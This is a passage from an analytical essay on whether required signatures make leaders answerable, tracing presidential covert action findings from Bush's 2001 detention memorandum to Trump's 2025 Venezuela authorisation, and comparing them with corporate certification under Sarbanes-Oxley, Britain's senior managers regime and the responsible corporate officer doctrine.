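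The law also does little to stop agencies from building a capability for covert action without careful review. The Senate committee did not want to prevent planning before a finding, including feasibility studies. It treated the pay and housing of American employees capable of covert action as administrative expenses, which are exempt. Since 2010, the President has had to consider whether a new undertaking expands authorities for research and development, but only if he has already approved a finding. An assassination project like the CIA's Executive Action might still get quite far before anyone had to ask the President to sign a finding.

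## Have signed findings made presidents answerable?

Signed findings have made it hard for a president to deny that he approved a covert action, but they have rarely made him answer for what his subordinates did under it. President George W. Bush signed the document under which the CIA opened secret prisons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. CIA records suggest that nobody from the agency described its interrogation techniques to him until 2006. In October 2025 President Trump told reporters that he had authorised the CIA to act in Venezuela, but he would not say whether it could kill the country's president.

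### What Bush signed in 2001

On 17 September 2001 Bush signed a memorandum of notification that let the CIA capture and detain people who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or were planning terrorism. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) calls these powers unprecedented. Until then the CIA could detain only specific, named people awaiting criminal charges. The memorandum let it choose whom to hold, on what evidence and for how long, but did not mention interrogation.

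Bush signed the memorandum, although the law may not have required him to, so it is clear that he approved secret detention. Radsan cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that the memorandum amended a counterterrorism finding Reagan had signed in May 1986. If so, the CIA's new powers rested partly on a judgment another president had made fifteen years earlier.

CIA officers well below the President were soon deciding which individuals to detain. In October 2001 George Tenet, the CIA's director, delegated the detention powers to two senior officers and told them to record every request and approval in writing. In December one of them dropped that rule and gave some officers "blanket approval" to decide who met the President's test. By March 2002 headquarters was telling staff that they could also detain people who were not important targets but might know about people who were. This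 went beyond the memorandum, as a CIA lawyer told officers in April 2003. The committee counted at least 119 detainees and concluded that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of them.

The CIA also treated the memorandum as its authority to interrogate. The Torture Database's *Approved Interogation Program*, a briefing paper prepared for the White House, cites Bush's memorandum and says the CIA had set up an interrogation programme "under this covert action authority". Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote that the 2001 authorities neither authorised nor contemplated coercive interrogation.

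Feinstein's reading is better. A power to detain terrorists probably implies a power to question them, but not to torture them. The CIA seems to have understood this at first, since in November 2001 its headquarters expected interrogators to keep to practices that American courts considered lawful.

### What Bush knew about the interrogations

In March 2002 the CIA was about to take custody of Abu Zubaydah, who it believed was a senior al-Qaeda member. At his daily intelligence briefing, Bush approved a proposal to hold him secretly in a foreign country. That summer the agency asked the Justice Department to approve harsh techniques for questioning him. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

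According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA expected that Bush would have to approve the techniques too. It drafted talking points for him that briefly described waterboarding, but removed the description after comments from Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel. On 2 August the National Security Council's legal adviser told Tenet's chief of staff that the President would not be briefed, but that Tenet had "policy approval" to go ahead. CIA records do not show who made that decision. The interrogators first waterboarded Abu Zubaydah two days later.

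A year later Tenet told the CIA's inspector general that he had never spoken to Bush about the programme. In May 2004 the inspector general recommended that Tenet brief the President, including on the deaths of detainees. Tenet replied that the director would decide whether Bush needed a briefing. According to CIA records, the agency first briefed Bush on the interrogation techniques on 8 April 2006. By then it had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. Bush expressed discomfort at the image of a man in a diaper, chained to a ceiling.

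Bush gave a different account in his autobiography, writing that he had discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002, before the CIA used them on Abu Zubaydah, and had personally approved them. The CIA pointed to this passage in its reply to the committee and admitted that its own records were incomplete. But John Rizzo, one of the agency's top lawyers at the time, wrote in a 2014 memoir that he believed every senior national security official except Bush had known about the techniques in 2002 and 2003.

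Bush claimed after leaving office that he had known, but the records did not support him, whereas investigators of earlier scandals had tried to show that a president knew more than he admitted. Tenet made his statement much closer to the events, which counts in its favour, though he made it to an investigator examining a programme in which prisoners had died. Rizzo could not have known about every private conversation between Tenet and Bush.

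The committee's evidence also had gaps. Its staff did not interview CIA officials, and the White House withheld about 9,400 documents while it considered claiming executive privilege, a president's right to keep some records from Congress. A page describing the techniques and signed by Bush would have settled the question, but the memorandum he signed dealt only with detention.

In 2006, officials were still prepared to separate Bush from the details. A draft press answer said that the President "was not of course involved in CIA's day to day operations", including decisions about how to question detainees. On White House instructions, the secretaries of state and defense also heard no specifics until September 2003. A CIA email from that July records a fear that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, "would blow his stack" if he learned what had been happening. Under the usual review of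 a covert action, both men would have had a chance to object and could later have testified about what the President had heard.

Congress also learned of the CIA's interrogation techniques late. The agency told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about them in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Most of the committee's other members learned of them on 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody.

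In February 2008 Congress passed a bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, and Bush vetoed it. The veto made him more answerable than the memorandum had, because he issued it in public, only he could issue it, and its subject was publicly known.

### How much can a president leave to the CIA?

Bush's memorandum raised the most serious question of delegation, because the authority he gave the CIA after the attacks apparently included killing. In November 2002 a missile from a Predator drone destroyed a car in Yemen and killed six people, one of them an American citizen. The administration did not admit its role, so Radsan concludes that the strike needed a finding of some kind. He asks whether the CIA's director could order such a strike under a broad authorisation or had to go back to the President.

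Radsan, who worked as a CIA lawyer from 2002 to 2004, thinks Tenet probably had authority to decide whether and when to attack people on a list. If so, Tenet, "not the President, was the man pulling the trigger". Radsan inferred this from press reports and memoirs because the authorisation was secret. Bush still followed the results, according to Woodward, who described him keeping photographs of 22 wanted terrorists in his desk and crossing them out as the men died or went to prison.

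Radsan thinks the Constitution lets a president leave the choice of individual targets to others. A president cannot let someone else veto a bill or pardon a criminal. Military command is different because it ranges from starting a war to choosing a building to bomb. President Johnson helped select bombing targets in Vietnam, while other presidents have left such choices to their generals. But Radsan doubts that Bush could have let his vice president decide whether to invade Iraq. By this reasoning, the President must decide whether the United States will kill terrorists in secret, but he may leave particular strikes to the CIA.

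Radsan thinks the 1991 Act limits delegation more tightly. He argues that a one-sentence finding that national security required "comprehensive covert action against al Qaeda" would break the spirit of the law, because the President would not have made a real decision about any operation. Radsan wants a finding to explain why the foreign country matters, what type of action the CIA will take and how it fits with the rest of American policy. He argues that the intelligence committees could not excuse a less detailed finding, because two committees cannot set aside a law that both houses passed.

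Radsan's test is sensible, but the Act does not expressly require the President to specify the type of action. The test also would not have prevented the trouble with the detention programme. Bush's document was 14 pages long, according to a CIA court filing described in the ACLU's *CIA Provides Further Details on Secret Interrogation Memos*. The document still did not mention the practice that later caused the scandal.

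### Do findings mainly protect the CIA's officers?

A finding protects the people who carry it out. If an operation goes wrong, an officer who helped to arm rebels or imprison a suspect can point to the finding and say that he acted on the President's orders. A sceptic of the signature rule could argue that this protection is its main effect, and that presidents sign because the CIA insists.

Some evidence supports the view that signed findings have made presidents answerable. emptywheel's *George Tenet's Bureaucratic CYA* (2012), a post on a national security blog, notes that Tenet asked for the power to detain suspects two days before Bush signed the memorandum. In January 2003 Tenet issued interrogation guidelines whose title cited the authorities behind the programme, which the post interprets as an attempt to protect himself. Tenet may also have wanted to control a programme that had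 grown without rules, since 40 of the 119 detainees had entered custody before the guidelines existed.

Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, observed that the agency preferred broad findings because it could expand an operation without asking again, while Congress preferred narrow ones. Radsan suggests that after several scandals, CIA officers may want presidents to sign findings as detailed as the documents a company files before selling shares, to protect the officers from lawsuits and prosecution. Cautious members of Congress may now prefer broad findings because they can blame whoever filled in the details.

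If Radsan is right, the officers' self-interest works as a check. An officer who needs the President's approval to protect himself has a reason to describe the operation plainly, because approval of something vague would not protect him. The CIA's talking points of July 2002, for example, mentioned waterboarding because the agency wanted Bush to approve it. Under the old system of nods and euphemisms, officers had a reason to be vague.

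A demand for approval restrains an agency only if the approval has to come from the President and he hears the truth. In this case the White House did not give the CIA the President's approval, and the CIA accepted a substitute. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said she would not object if the attorney general found the techniques legal. The Justice Department then declared them legal, relying partly on inaccurate information from the CIA. In 2003 the agency sought reassurance again, worried by public statements that the administration treated detainees humanely. Senior officials renewed the programme after the CIA had given some of them inaccurate information too.

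Justice Department opinions and a contract provided most of the legal protection for the officers and contractors involved in the CIA's detention programme. Bush's signature contributed much less, because the document he signed did not mention interrogation. The Justice Department investigated the programme from 2008 to 2012 and brought no charges, and the Obama administration declined to prosecute the officials who had authorised it. The CIA agreed to cover the legal liability of the company its contract psychologists had set up to run interrogations, and has paid out more than $1 million.

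### Has the requirement stopped or changed an operation?

The clearest known case concerns Osama bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission reported that in December 1998 President Clinton approved a memorandum letting the CIA's Afghan tribal allies kill bin Laden if they could not capture him. Two months later the CIA asked for the same authority for the Northern Alliance, an armed group fighting the Taliban. Clinton replaced the important words in the draft with more ambiguous ones. He later told the Commission he did not remember why.

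This is strong evidence that at least one president read what he was signing and changed it. The document also mattered to the people who received it. White House officials told the Commission that Clinton had wanted bin Laden dead, while CIA officials said they had understood that their agents could kill him only during a genuine attempt to capture him. Officials had disagreed in the same way over Castro, but this time investigators could read the President's instructions. After 2001, critics of this caution complained that the CIA should have tried to kill bin Laden outright.

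The detention programme is a less encouraging example. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA put some detainees in another country's facilities because those detainees did not meet the standard in Bush's memorandum. The memorandum therefore affected where the CIA held them, but did not lead it to release them.

Telling Congress can also change operations. Radsan writes that even the threat of a leak may lead an administration to modify or abandon a covert action, though he gives no example there. Cases in which a president refused to sign would be the best evidence that the signature itself matters, but they are the least likely to become public because a refusal creates no finding for historians to read. The scarcity of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that presidents sign whatever they receive.

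Counting operations does not solve the problem. Totals exist for the operations approved under Kennedy and Johnson, but there is no public list of findings since 1974 to compare them with. Such a list would also count something different, because one broad finding can cover dozens of projects that might once have been approved separately. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke has counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, but her series ends in 1989, before the law mentioned a signature, and it leaves out ordinary propaganda and smaller projects.

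Covert action fell sharply after 1974. Radsan writes that it almost stopped under Ford and in Carter's first years, and Turner remembered that "the covert action cupboard was bare" when he arrived in 1977. But Radsan attributes the decline to the caution that followed the Nixon-era scandals. Congressional investigations, hostile press coverage and the end of the Vietnam War came at about the same time as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. Covert action grew again after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while the amendment was still in force. No available count can show that requiring a finding, or a signature, made covert action rarer.

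Counts of recent operations have the same weakness. In *Trump's Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, Turse (2026) counted more than 20 military interventions and conflicts during Trump's years in office. He warned that the real number could be much higher, partly because the law on covert action allows the CIA to fight in secret.

### Venezuela: an authority the President admits

On 15 October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Trump had signed a finding on Venezuela. According to TRT World, the newspaper's anonymous sources said the finding allowed the CIA to carry out lethal operations there, alone or as part of a larger military campaign. When reporters asked Trump about it the same day, he confirmed that he had authorised the CIA to act. His stated reasons were that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from there.

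Presidents seldom acknowledge covert action publicly, as PBS (2025) observed. President Obama announced the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden only after it was over, whereas Trump acknowledged the CIA's authority to act while the agency could still use it.

A reporter then asked whether the CIA could "take out" Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Trump neither confirmed nor denied that it could. He called it "a ridiculous question" and asked whether it would not be ridiculous for him to answer. TRT World reported that he had declined to answer. Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Trump authorizes CIA operations in Venezuela*, took his reply to mean that he had ruled out such an operation, but his words do not support that reading.

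The exchange resembles the hints of the 1960s, when officials could not agree on whether a president's words had meant killing. But a written finding should now exist, and the law requires the chairmen of the intelligence committees to receive signed copies. They should know more about the finding's scope than the reporters did, but they cannot lawfully tell the public what a classified document contains. Trump could have released the text but did not, so the public could not check whether the reasons in it matched the ones he gave for the operation.

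The CIA attacked a Venezuelan port facility with a drone on 24 December, according to The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025). It was the first known American attack on Venezuelan soil. People briefed on the operation told The New York Times that nobody had died (*C.I.A. Conducted Drone Strike on Port in Venezuela*, 2025). Trump confirmed on 29 December that the United States was responsible, but declined to say who had carried out the attack or how. Anonymous sources named the CIA, although the agency had not said whether it took part, The Washington Times (2025) noted two days later.

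Trump's admission fits badly with the law's definition of covert action, which requires an intention to keep the American role unacknowledged. A lawyer could therefore argue that a strike Trump always planned to claim needed no finding. The American military's attacks on boats in the Caribbean, which had killed 27 people by mid-October according to WBHM's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*, did not require one because the government announced them. A president can avoid the signature requirement by using the armed forces and acknowledging what they do.

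American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and brought him to face drug and terrorism charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The US government acknowledged the capture, so the finding may have mattered only for secret work beforehand. Maduro's survival does not show whether Trump had authorised the CIA to kill him.

Congress has since turned to Venezuela's future. *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, by Seelke, covers events up to late October 2026, when the opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile and pressed for elections in 2027. The measures Seelke lists include $50 million for democracy programmes, oversight of American economic and security deals, and required reports on the transition. These may make the administration explain its policy, but they do not address what Trump authorised the CIA to do in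 2025. Members who regard Maduro's removal as a success have little reason to reopen that question.

### Why use deniability that nobody believes?

Trump's openness looks less strange in light of Cormac and Aldrich's 2018 argument that governments often have a purpose in covert action other than hiding their role. They argued that leaders continue operations that everyone attributes to them because the uncertainty is useful. An opponent who suspects the CIA but cannot tell what it will do next may grow afraid or distrust his own officers. They therefore define covert action as interference that a government does not acknowledge, whether or not anyone is fooled.

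Trump nearly gave this explanation himself. After refusing to answer the question about Maduro, he said, "I think Venezuela is feeling heat." Channels TV's *Trump Indicates Approval Of CIA Action Against Venezuela* (2025) reports that Maduro denounced "coups d'état orchestrated by the CIA" and ordered military exercises. He might have done so anyway, since the United States had just struck another boat.

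Michael Poznansky, another political scientist, argues that leaders overthrow foreign governments secretly to avoid being seen to break the rule against interfering in other states, which would damage their credibility and expose them to charges of hypocrisy. A leader who does not mind those charges has less to lose by admitting the operation. This may help to explain Trump's behaviour, although it is hard to know how he weighed the consequences.

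Both arguments concern state deniability rather than presidential deniability. Trump gave up part of both kinds. After October he could not plausibly claim that the CIA had gone into Venezuela without his approval, and Venezuelans had reason to suspect the United States whenever something exploded. He could still deny having approved any particular act. He could also take credit for being tough while citing secrecy as grounds for refusing to discuss what he had allowed.

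### What can a signature lead to?

The most likely penalty for a president is political, as it was for Reagan, and it depends on the public learning what he approved. Bush won re-election in November 2004, almost two years before he acknowledged the CIA's prisons.

The government also fought for years to keep the 2001 memorandum secret. According to emptywheel, the Obama administration defended that secrecy in a federal appeals court, and the memorandum's role became officially public only with the Senate report. By then Bush had been out of office for almost six years, so the disclosure may have come too late to influence voters.

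Congress can act sooner because it learns of findings sooner. It can question officials, change the law or withhold money, though DeVine describes such remedies as rarely used. One reason is that overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses, as the 2008 bill on interrogation showed. Another is that reporting a finding to members makes them share responsibility for it. Radsan points out that committees that neither object nor cut off the money have in effect accepted the operation. Members who knew about it and stayed silent will find it awkward to condemn the President later.

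A signed finding is also unlikely to lead to impeachment. It would make it easier to prove that a president had approved an operation, but it would also show that he had followed the procedure Congress laid down. Impeachment is a greater danger for a president who avoids that procedure, as Reagan did when he kept the arms sales to Iran from Congress. The House of Representatives has never impeached a president over a covert action. It came closest in July 1974, when its Judiciary Committee rejected, by 26 to 12, a charge that Nixon had hidden the bombing of Cambodia from Congress.

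Prosecuting a former president has become much harder since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. United States* in July 2024. The case arose from charges that Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election. The Court held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, and at least a presumption of immunity for his other official acts. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the case would not intrude on the work of the executive branch. A former president has no immunity for unofficial acts.

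The Supreme Court has not said whether a president has absolute or only presumptive immunity for covert action. Congress has funded and regulated covert action for decades, which suggests that the power is shared and the immunity is only presumptive. A president's lawyers would claim absolute immunity, arguing that he acts as commander in chief and conducts foreign relations. Either way, approving a covert action is almost certainly an official act. The Court also ruled that an act does not become unofficial merely because it allegedly broke the law, and that judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official.

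The signature is therefore of little use to a prosecutor, because it proves both that the President approved the operation and that he was acting as President. The Court also barred prosecutors from using immune official acts as evidence when they charge a former president over other conduct, so a jury might never see the finding. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who ordered commandos to assassinate a political rival. The majority dismissed such examples as fear-mongering but did not explain why the immunity would not apply.

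Even before the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, a president faced little risk of prosecution over a finding, as Reagan's case had shown. The ruling matters most when a president signs a finding that authorises a crime, such as torture. The covert action statute forbids this, but he would probably be immune from prosecution.

The immunity the Supreme Court gave presidents does not cover their subordinates. A CIA officer who commits torture can still face trial even if the President signed an order for it. The President could pardon him, but the officer could not count on a pardon when he received the order, so he has a strong reason to ask what the law allows as well as whether the President has signed.

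## Does naming a responsible official deter abuse elsewhere?

Rules that name a responsible officer have made it clearer who answers for what, but the evidence that they prevent wrongdoing is thin. Since 2002 the chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to sign a certification of their companies' accounts. Since 2016 senior managers of British banks have had to accept written responsibility for parts of the business. These rules cover thousands of people, so researchers can count cases and compare firms, which is hardly possible with presidents. But regulators have punished few of them, and most studies cannot separate the effect of the signature from the effects of other reforms made at the same time.

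### What a signature might do

Suppose the head of a chemical company has to sign a yearly statement that its storage tanks are safe. Before signing, she asks for inspection reports she would otherwise never have read, learns about a rusting tank and has it repaired. Having to sign made her find out the facts, but it can do this only if the statement is specific enough to raise questions.

If she signs and a tank later leaks, investigators have proof of what she vouched for. They can punish her more easily, so a false statement is riskier for her than silence. She may also think harder about the tanks because her name will be on the page, even if she expects no punishment.

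The requirement can also help the chief executive's subordinates. An engineer who is told to declare an uninspected tank safe can reply that the chief executive would be signing a false statement. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had a similar ground for refusal in 1985, when he told his staff to do nothing more for the Iran shipments without a finding.

These effects can occur separately. A chief executive who signs a stack of forms without reading them creates proof that she approved them but learns nothing about what they say. If she fears prison, she may even avoid asking about the tanks so that she can later claim she signed in good faith.

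### Why a severe penalty may deter little

Suppose an executive can earn a $1 million bonus by hiding a loss. If convicted, he would lose his job, his savings and years of freedom, and he would pay $50 million to avoid that. One such fraud in ten is detected. Prosecutors charge one in five of the executives who are caught, and juries convict half of those charged. His chance of conviction is 10 per cent × 20 per cent × 50 per cent, or 1 per cent. The expected cost of the fraud is 1 per cent of $50 million, or $500,000, which is half the bonus.

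| Invented case | Detected | Charged if detected | Convicted if charged | Overall chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% | $500,000 |
| No signature, penalty doubled | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| Signature makes conviction easier | 10% | 20% | 75% | 1.5% | $750,000 |
| Signature also leads to more charges | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2.25% | $1,125,000 |

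Doubling the penalty is only just enough to make the fraud not worth his trouble. The signature deters him slightly more, but only if it leads prosecutors to bring more cases. It doesn't help anyone discover the fraud in any of these scenarios.

The arithmetic probably overstates how much severe penalties deter, because it treats a doubled sentence as twice as bad. A second twenty years in prison adds little for a man of sixty. In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives may weigh risks more carefully than burglars do, but a careful executive would also take into account a chance of conviction as low as 1 per cent.

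### Signing a company's accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 7241 (Corporate responsibility for financial reports)*).

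That qualification protects an honest executive whose staff have deceived him, but also gives a dishonest one a defence. Section 302 is meant to limit this defence by making the signers responsible for internal controls. They must certify that they designed these controls so that people inside the company will bring them important information, and that they have told the auditors of any fraud involving managers.

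Section 906 requires a second statement from the same two officers, certifying that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. This requirement is part of the criminal code, as Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) shows. An officer who signs knowing that the report does not meet both standards faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If he does so wilfully, the maximums rise to twenty years and $5 million.

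The first tests of whether certification matters used an order that predated the Act. On 27 June 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the heads of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. If a signature gave investors new information, share prices should have risen around the time companies certified and fallen for companies that missed the deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found neither effect. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

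*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found that the shares of certifying companies did, on average, rise by more than the general market would explain. Shares in the 42 bank holding companies under the order also rose, by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the day of certification, mostly because of those that signed early. The effect was largest at banks whose business was hard for outsiders to judge, where a signature should be most informative. The evidence on share prices is therefore mixed, and any gain was small.

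None of these price studies could show whether signing makes executives more honest. The companies had already prepared the figures when the order arrived, and a chief executive who had been lying for years had a strong reason to keep lying.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers had voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest companies were probably more willing to volunteer, so the finding does not show that forcing a dishonest executive to sign would change his behaviour.

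A 2008 study by Cohen, Dey and Lys compared American companies before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Executives had increasingly used accounting estimates to improve their reported profits until 2002, and then did so much less. After 2002 they made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. An executive who cuts research can still truthfully certify the accounts, so some of the manipulation may have shifted to methods that certification does not cover. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and the accounting scandals had frightened executives.

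India provides a slightly better comparison, because a 2013 law required certification of annual accounts but not quarterly ones. A manager who rounds a profit of 1.99 billion rupees up to 2.01 billion changes the second digit from nine to zero. Before 2013, Indian companies reported suspiciously many zeros and too few nines in that position. Afterwards the pattern faded from annual profits but persisted in quarterly ones. This is what one would expect if certification worked, though other parts of the law could also have affected annual accounts.

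### The chief executive who said he did not know

Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. In 2003 he became the first chief executive to face charges under Sarbanes-Oxley. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty, including all five of its former chief financial officers, who testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

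Scrushy did not dispute that he had vouched for the accounts, and his signature proved it. Prosecutors still had to convince a jury that he knew the figures were false, as they would have before 2002. In 2009 a civil judge, applying a lower standard of proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion for the fraud.

One trial is weak evidence of how juries decide in general. Earlier in 2005 another jury convicted WorldCom's former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who had also blamed his subordinates. Prosecutors relied on older fraud laws and his finance chief's testimony, not on a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate.

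HealthSouth also shows how a signature requirement can help a subordinate refuse, and how easily this can fail. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, testified that he had balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002 and had wanted to resign. His colleagues persuaded him to sign. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification.

The chief executive of a large company cannot check its accounts personally. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, in which division managers sign statements about their own figures and the chief executive relies on these when signing for the whole company. The Act does not require this, but it can work well. For example, if a manager refuses to sign because a warehouse is missing stock, the chief executive learns of a problem that might otherwise have gone unreported.

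But sub-certification also gives the chief executive a defence, because he can produce forty signed statements and say that he asked everyone and that everyone assured him. If each manager has in turn relied on the person below, the statements may ultimately depend on the word of an accounts clerk who was told what to write. In the CIA's plot against Lumumba, officials similarly relied on the people above them, each assuming that his superior had received the order. The strength of the chief executive's defence depends on whether the law lets a senior officer rely on a statement he never tested.

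### Britain's senior managers

British law is stricter about such reliance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began at banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

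Every senior manager has a written statement setting out in advance which parts of the business he answers for. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those parts, the regulators can punish him for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not have to show that he knew about the breach. Parliament originally meant to make the manager prove he had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that rule took effect.

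An official who relies on other people's assurances can be held personally responsible, as happened to Carlos Abarca, technology chief of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Before the move, the supplier had sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that much of the letter described what the supplier expected to do and that Abarca should have questioned it. In 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620.

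The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that 94 per cent of the senior managers who responded, and 96 per cent of firms, thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. A larger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which the PRA acknowledged was a reason for caution.

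Better evidence came from the Banking Standards Board, an independent body that surveyed bank employees, who had less reason than their employers to please the PRA. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent by 2019. But the increase is modest, the survey had expanded in the meantime, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

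The PRA found less evidence of an effect in firms' records. Firms cut the variable pay of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but separate pay rules already existed, so the PRA could not confirm from the data that the regime had added to these cuts. In about four and a half years, firms reported disciplining senior managers for breaching the conduct rules only 16 times, against roughly 7,850 senior roles. The PRA called this number "modest".

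The regime seems to have helped most with day-to-day supervision. About 70 per cent of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. When they find a problem at a bank, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will fix it. A manager who knows the regulator will later ask him about a weakness has a reason to fix it, even if nobody fines him.

### How often do regulators punish a senior manager?

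Regulators rarely punish senior managers under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). The PRA had opened 26 investigations of individuals by late 2020, in a count that had begun by January 2016, but the concluded cases mainly involved breaches of older standards. The FCA opened 34 investigations in nearly five years and completed one successful enforcement action, according to figures obtained under freedom of information law (Sheen, *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*).

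More recent figures are harder to interpret because the FCA does not count senior managers separately. On 31 March 2026 it had 218 individuals under investigation, and in the preceding year it fined 18 people a total of £7.0 million. These numbers include fraudsters and insider dealers who never held a senior role at a bank. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without his consent, but it did not do so in either of the last two years.

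Linklaters, a law firm, put the number of open FCA investigations at about one for every 5,000 senior management roles, which suggests that an investigation must seem remote to someone in the job. The figure doesn't measure the chance that a guilty manager will be caught, because most of the 5,000 have presumably done nothing wrong.

Several of the best-known cases also concern what managers told the regulator. The FCA fined Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for failing to deal with it openly and with integrity. He had approved a letter from Barclays that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Browne Jacobson called the case an outlier among those of 2025. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor, the head of a small investment bank, £99,600 for not reporting foreign investigations and sanctions. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+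 View* (2026) reports that he has taken the case to a tribunal. An omission of this kind is fairly simple to prove, but it is harder to show that a manager's supervision of a large department fell below a reasonable standard, and Abarca's case remains unusual.

Few punishments could mean that the regime deters most misconduct, or that regulators seldom detect it or cannot prove it, and the count alone doesn't show which. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly for supervision and treats enforcement as a last resort. That makes the small number less surprising but doesn't show how much misconduct the regime deters.

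Technology may make proof even harder. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of artificial intelligence in retail finance, warned that managers may struggle to show meaningful control over systems that act largely on their own. Simmons & Simmons note that no respondents wanted to change the accountability model, but the review called for more guidance on what "reasonable steps" would mean.

### Convicting an officer who did not know

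Under American food and drug law, a court can convict an executive without proof that he knew of a violation or was careless. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. The company shipped some drugs that were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments.

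In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" could do something about it, while the customers were helpless. This reasoning became known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. The company's legal chief told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it, and Park took no further steps. When the inspectors came back a few months later, conditions had improved but there were still rodents.

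The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he had been fined $250. The government had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Trusting the manager in Baltimore was not enough, particularly because inspectors had earlier found a similar problem in Philadelphia.

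| Rule | What the officer signs | What the authorities must prove | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | A statement that the accounts are sound | He knew they were not | 20 years in prison |
| Senior Managers Regime | A statement of his responsibilities | He failed to take reasonable steps | An unlimited fine and a ban |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Nothing | He had authority to prevent the violation and did not | 1 year in prison for a first offence |

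Only section 906 requires proof of what the officer knew, and it carries by far the longest prison sentence. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive gains nothing by staying ignorant. The Church Committee tried to do something similar for presidents by judging them on what they should have known. The doctrine also requires no signature, because the executive's authority over the warehouse makes him responsible.

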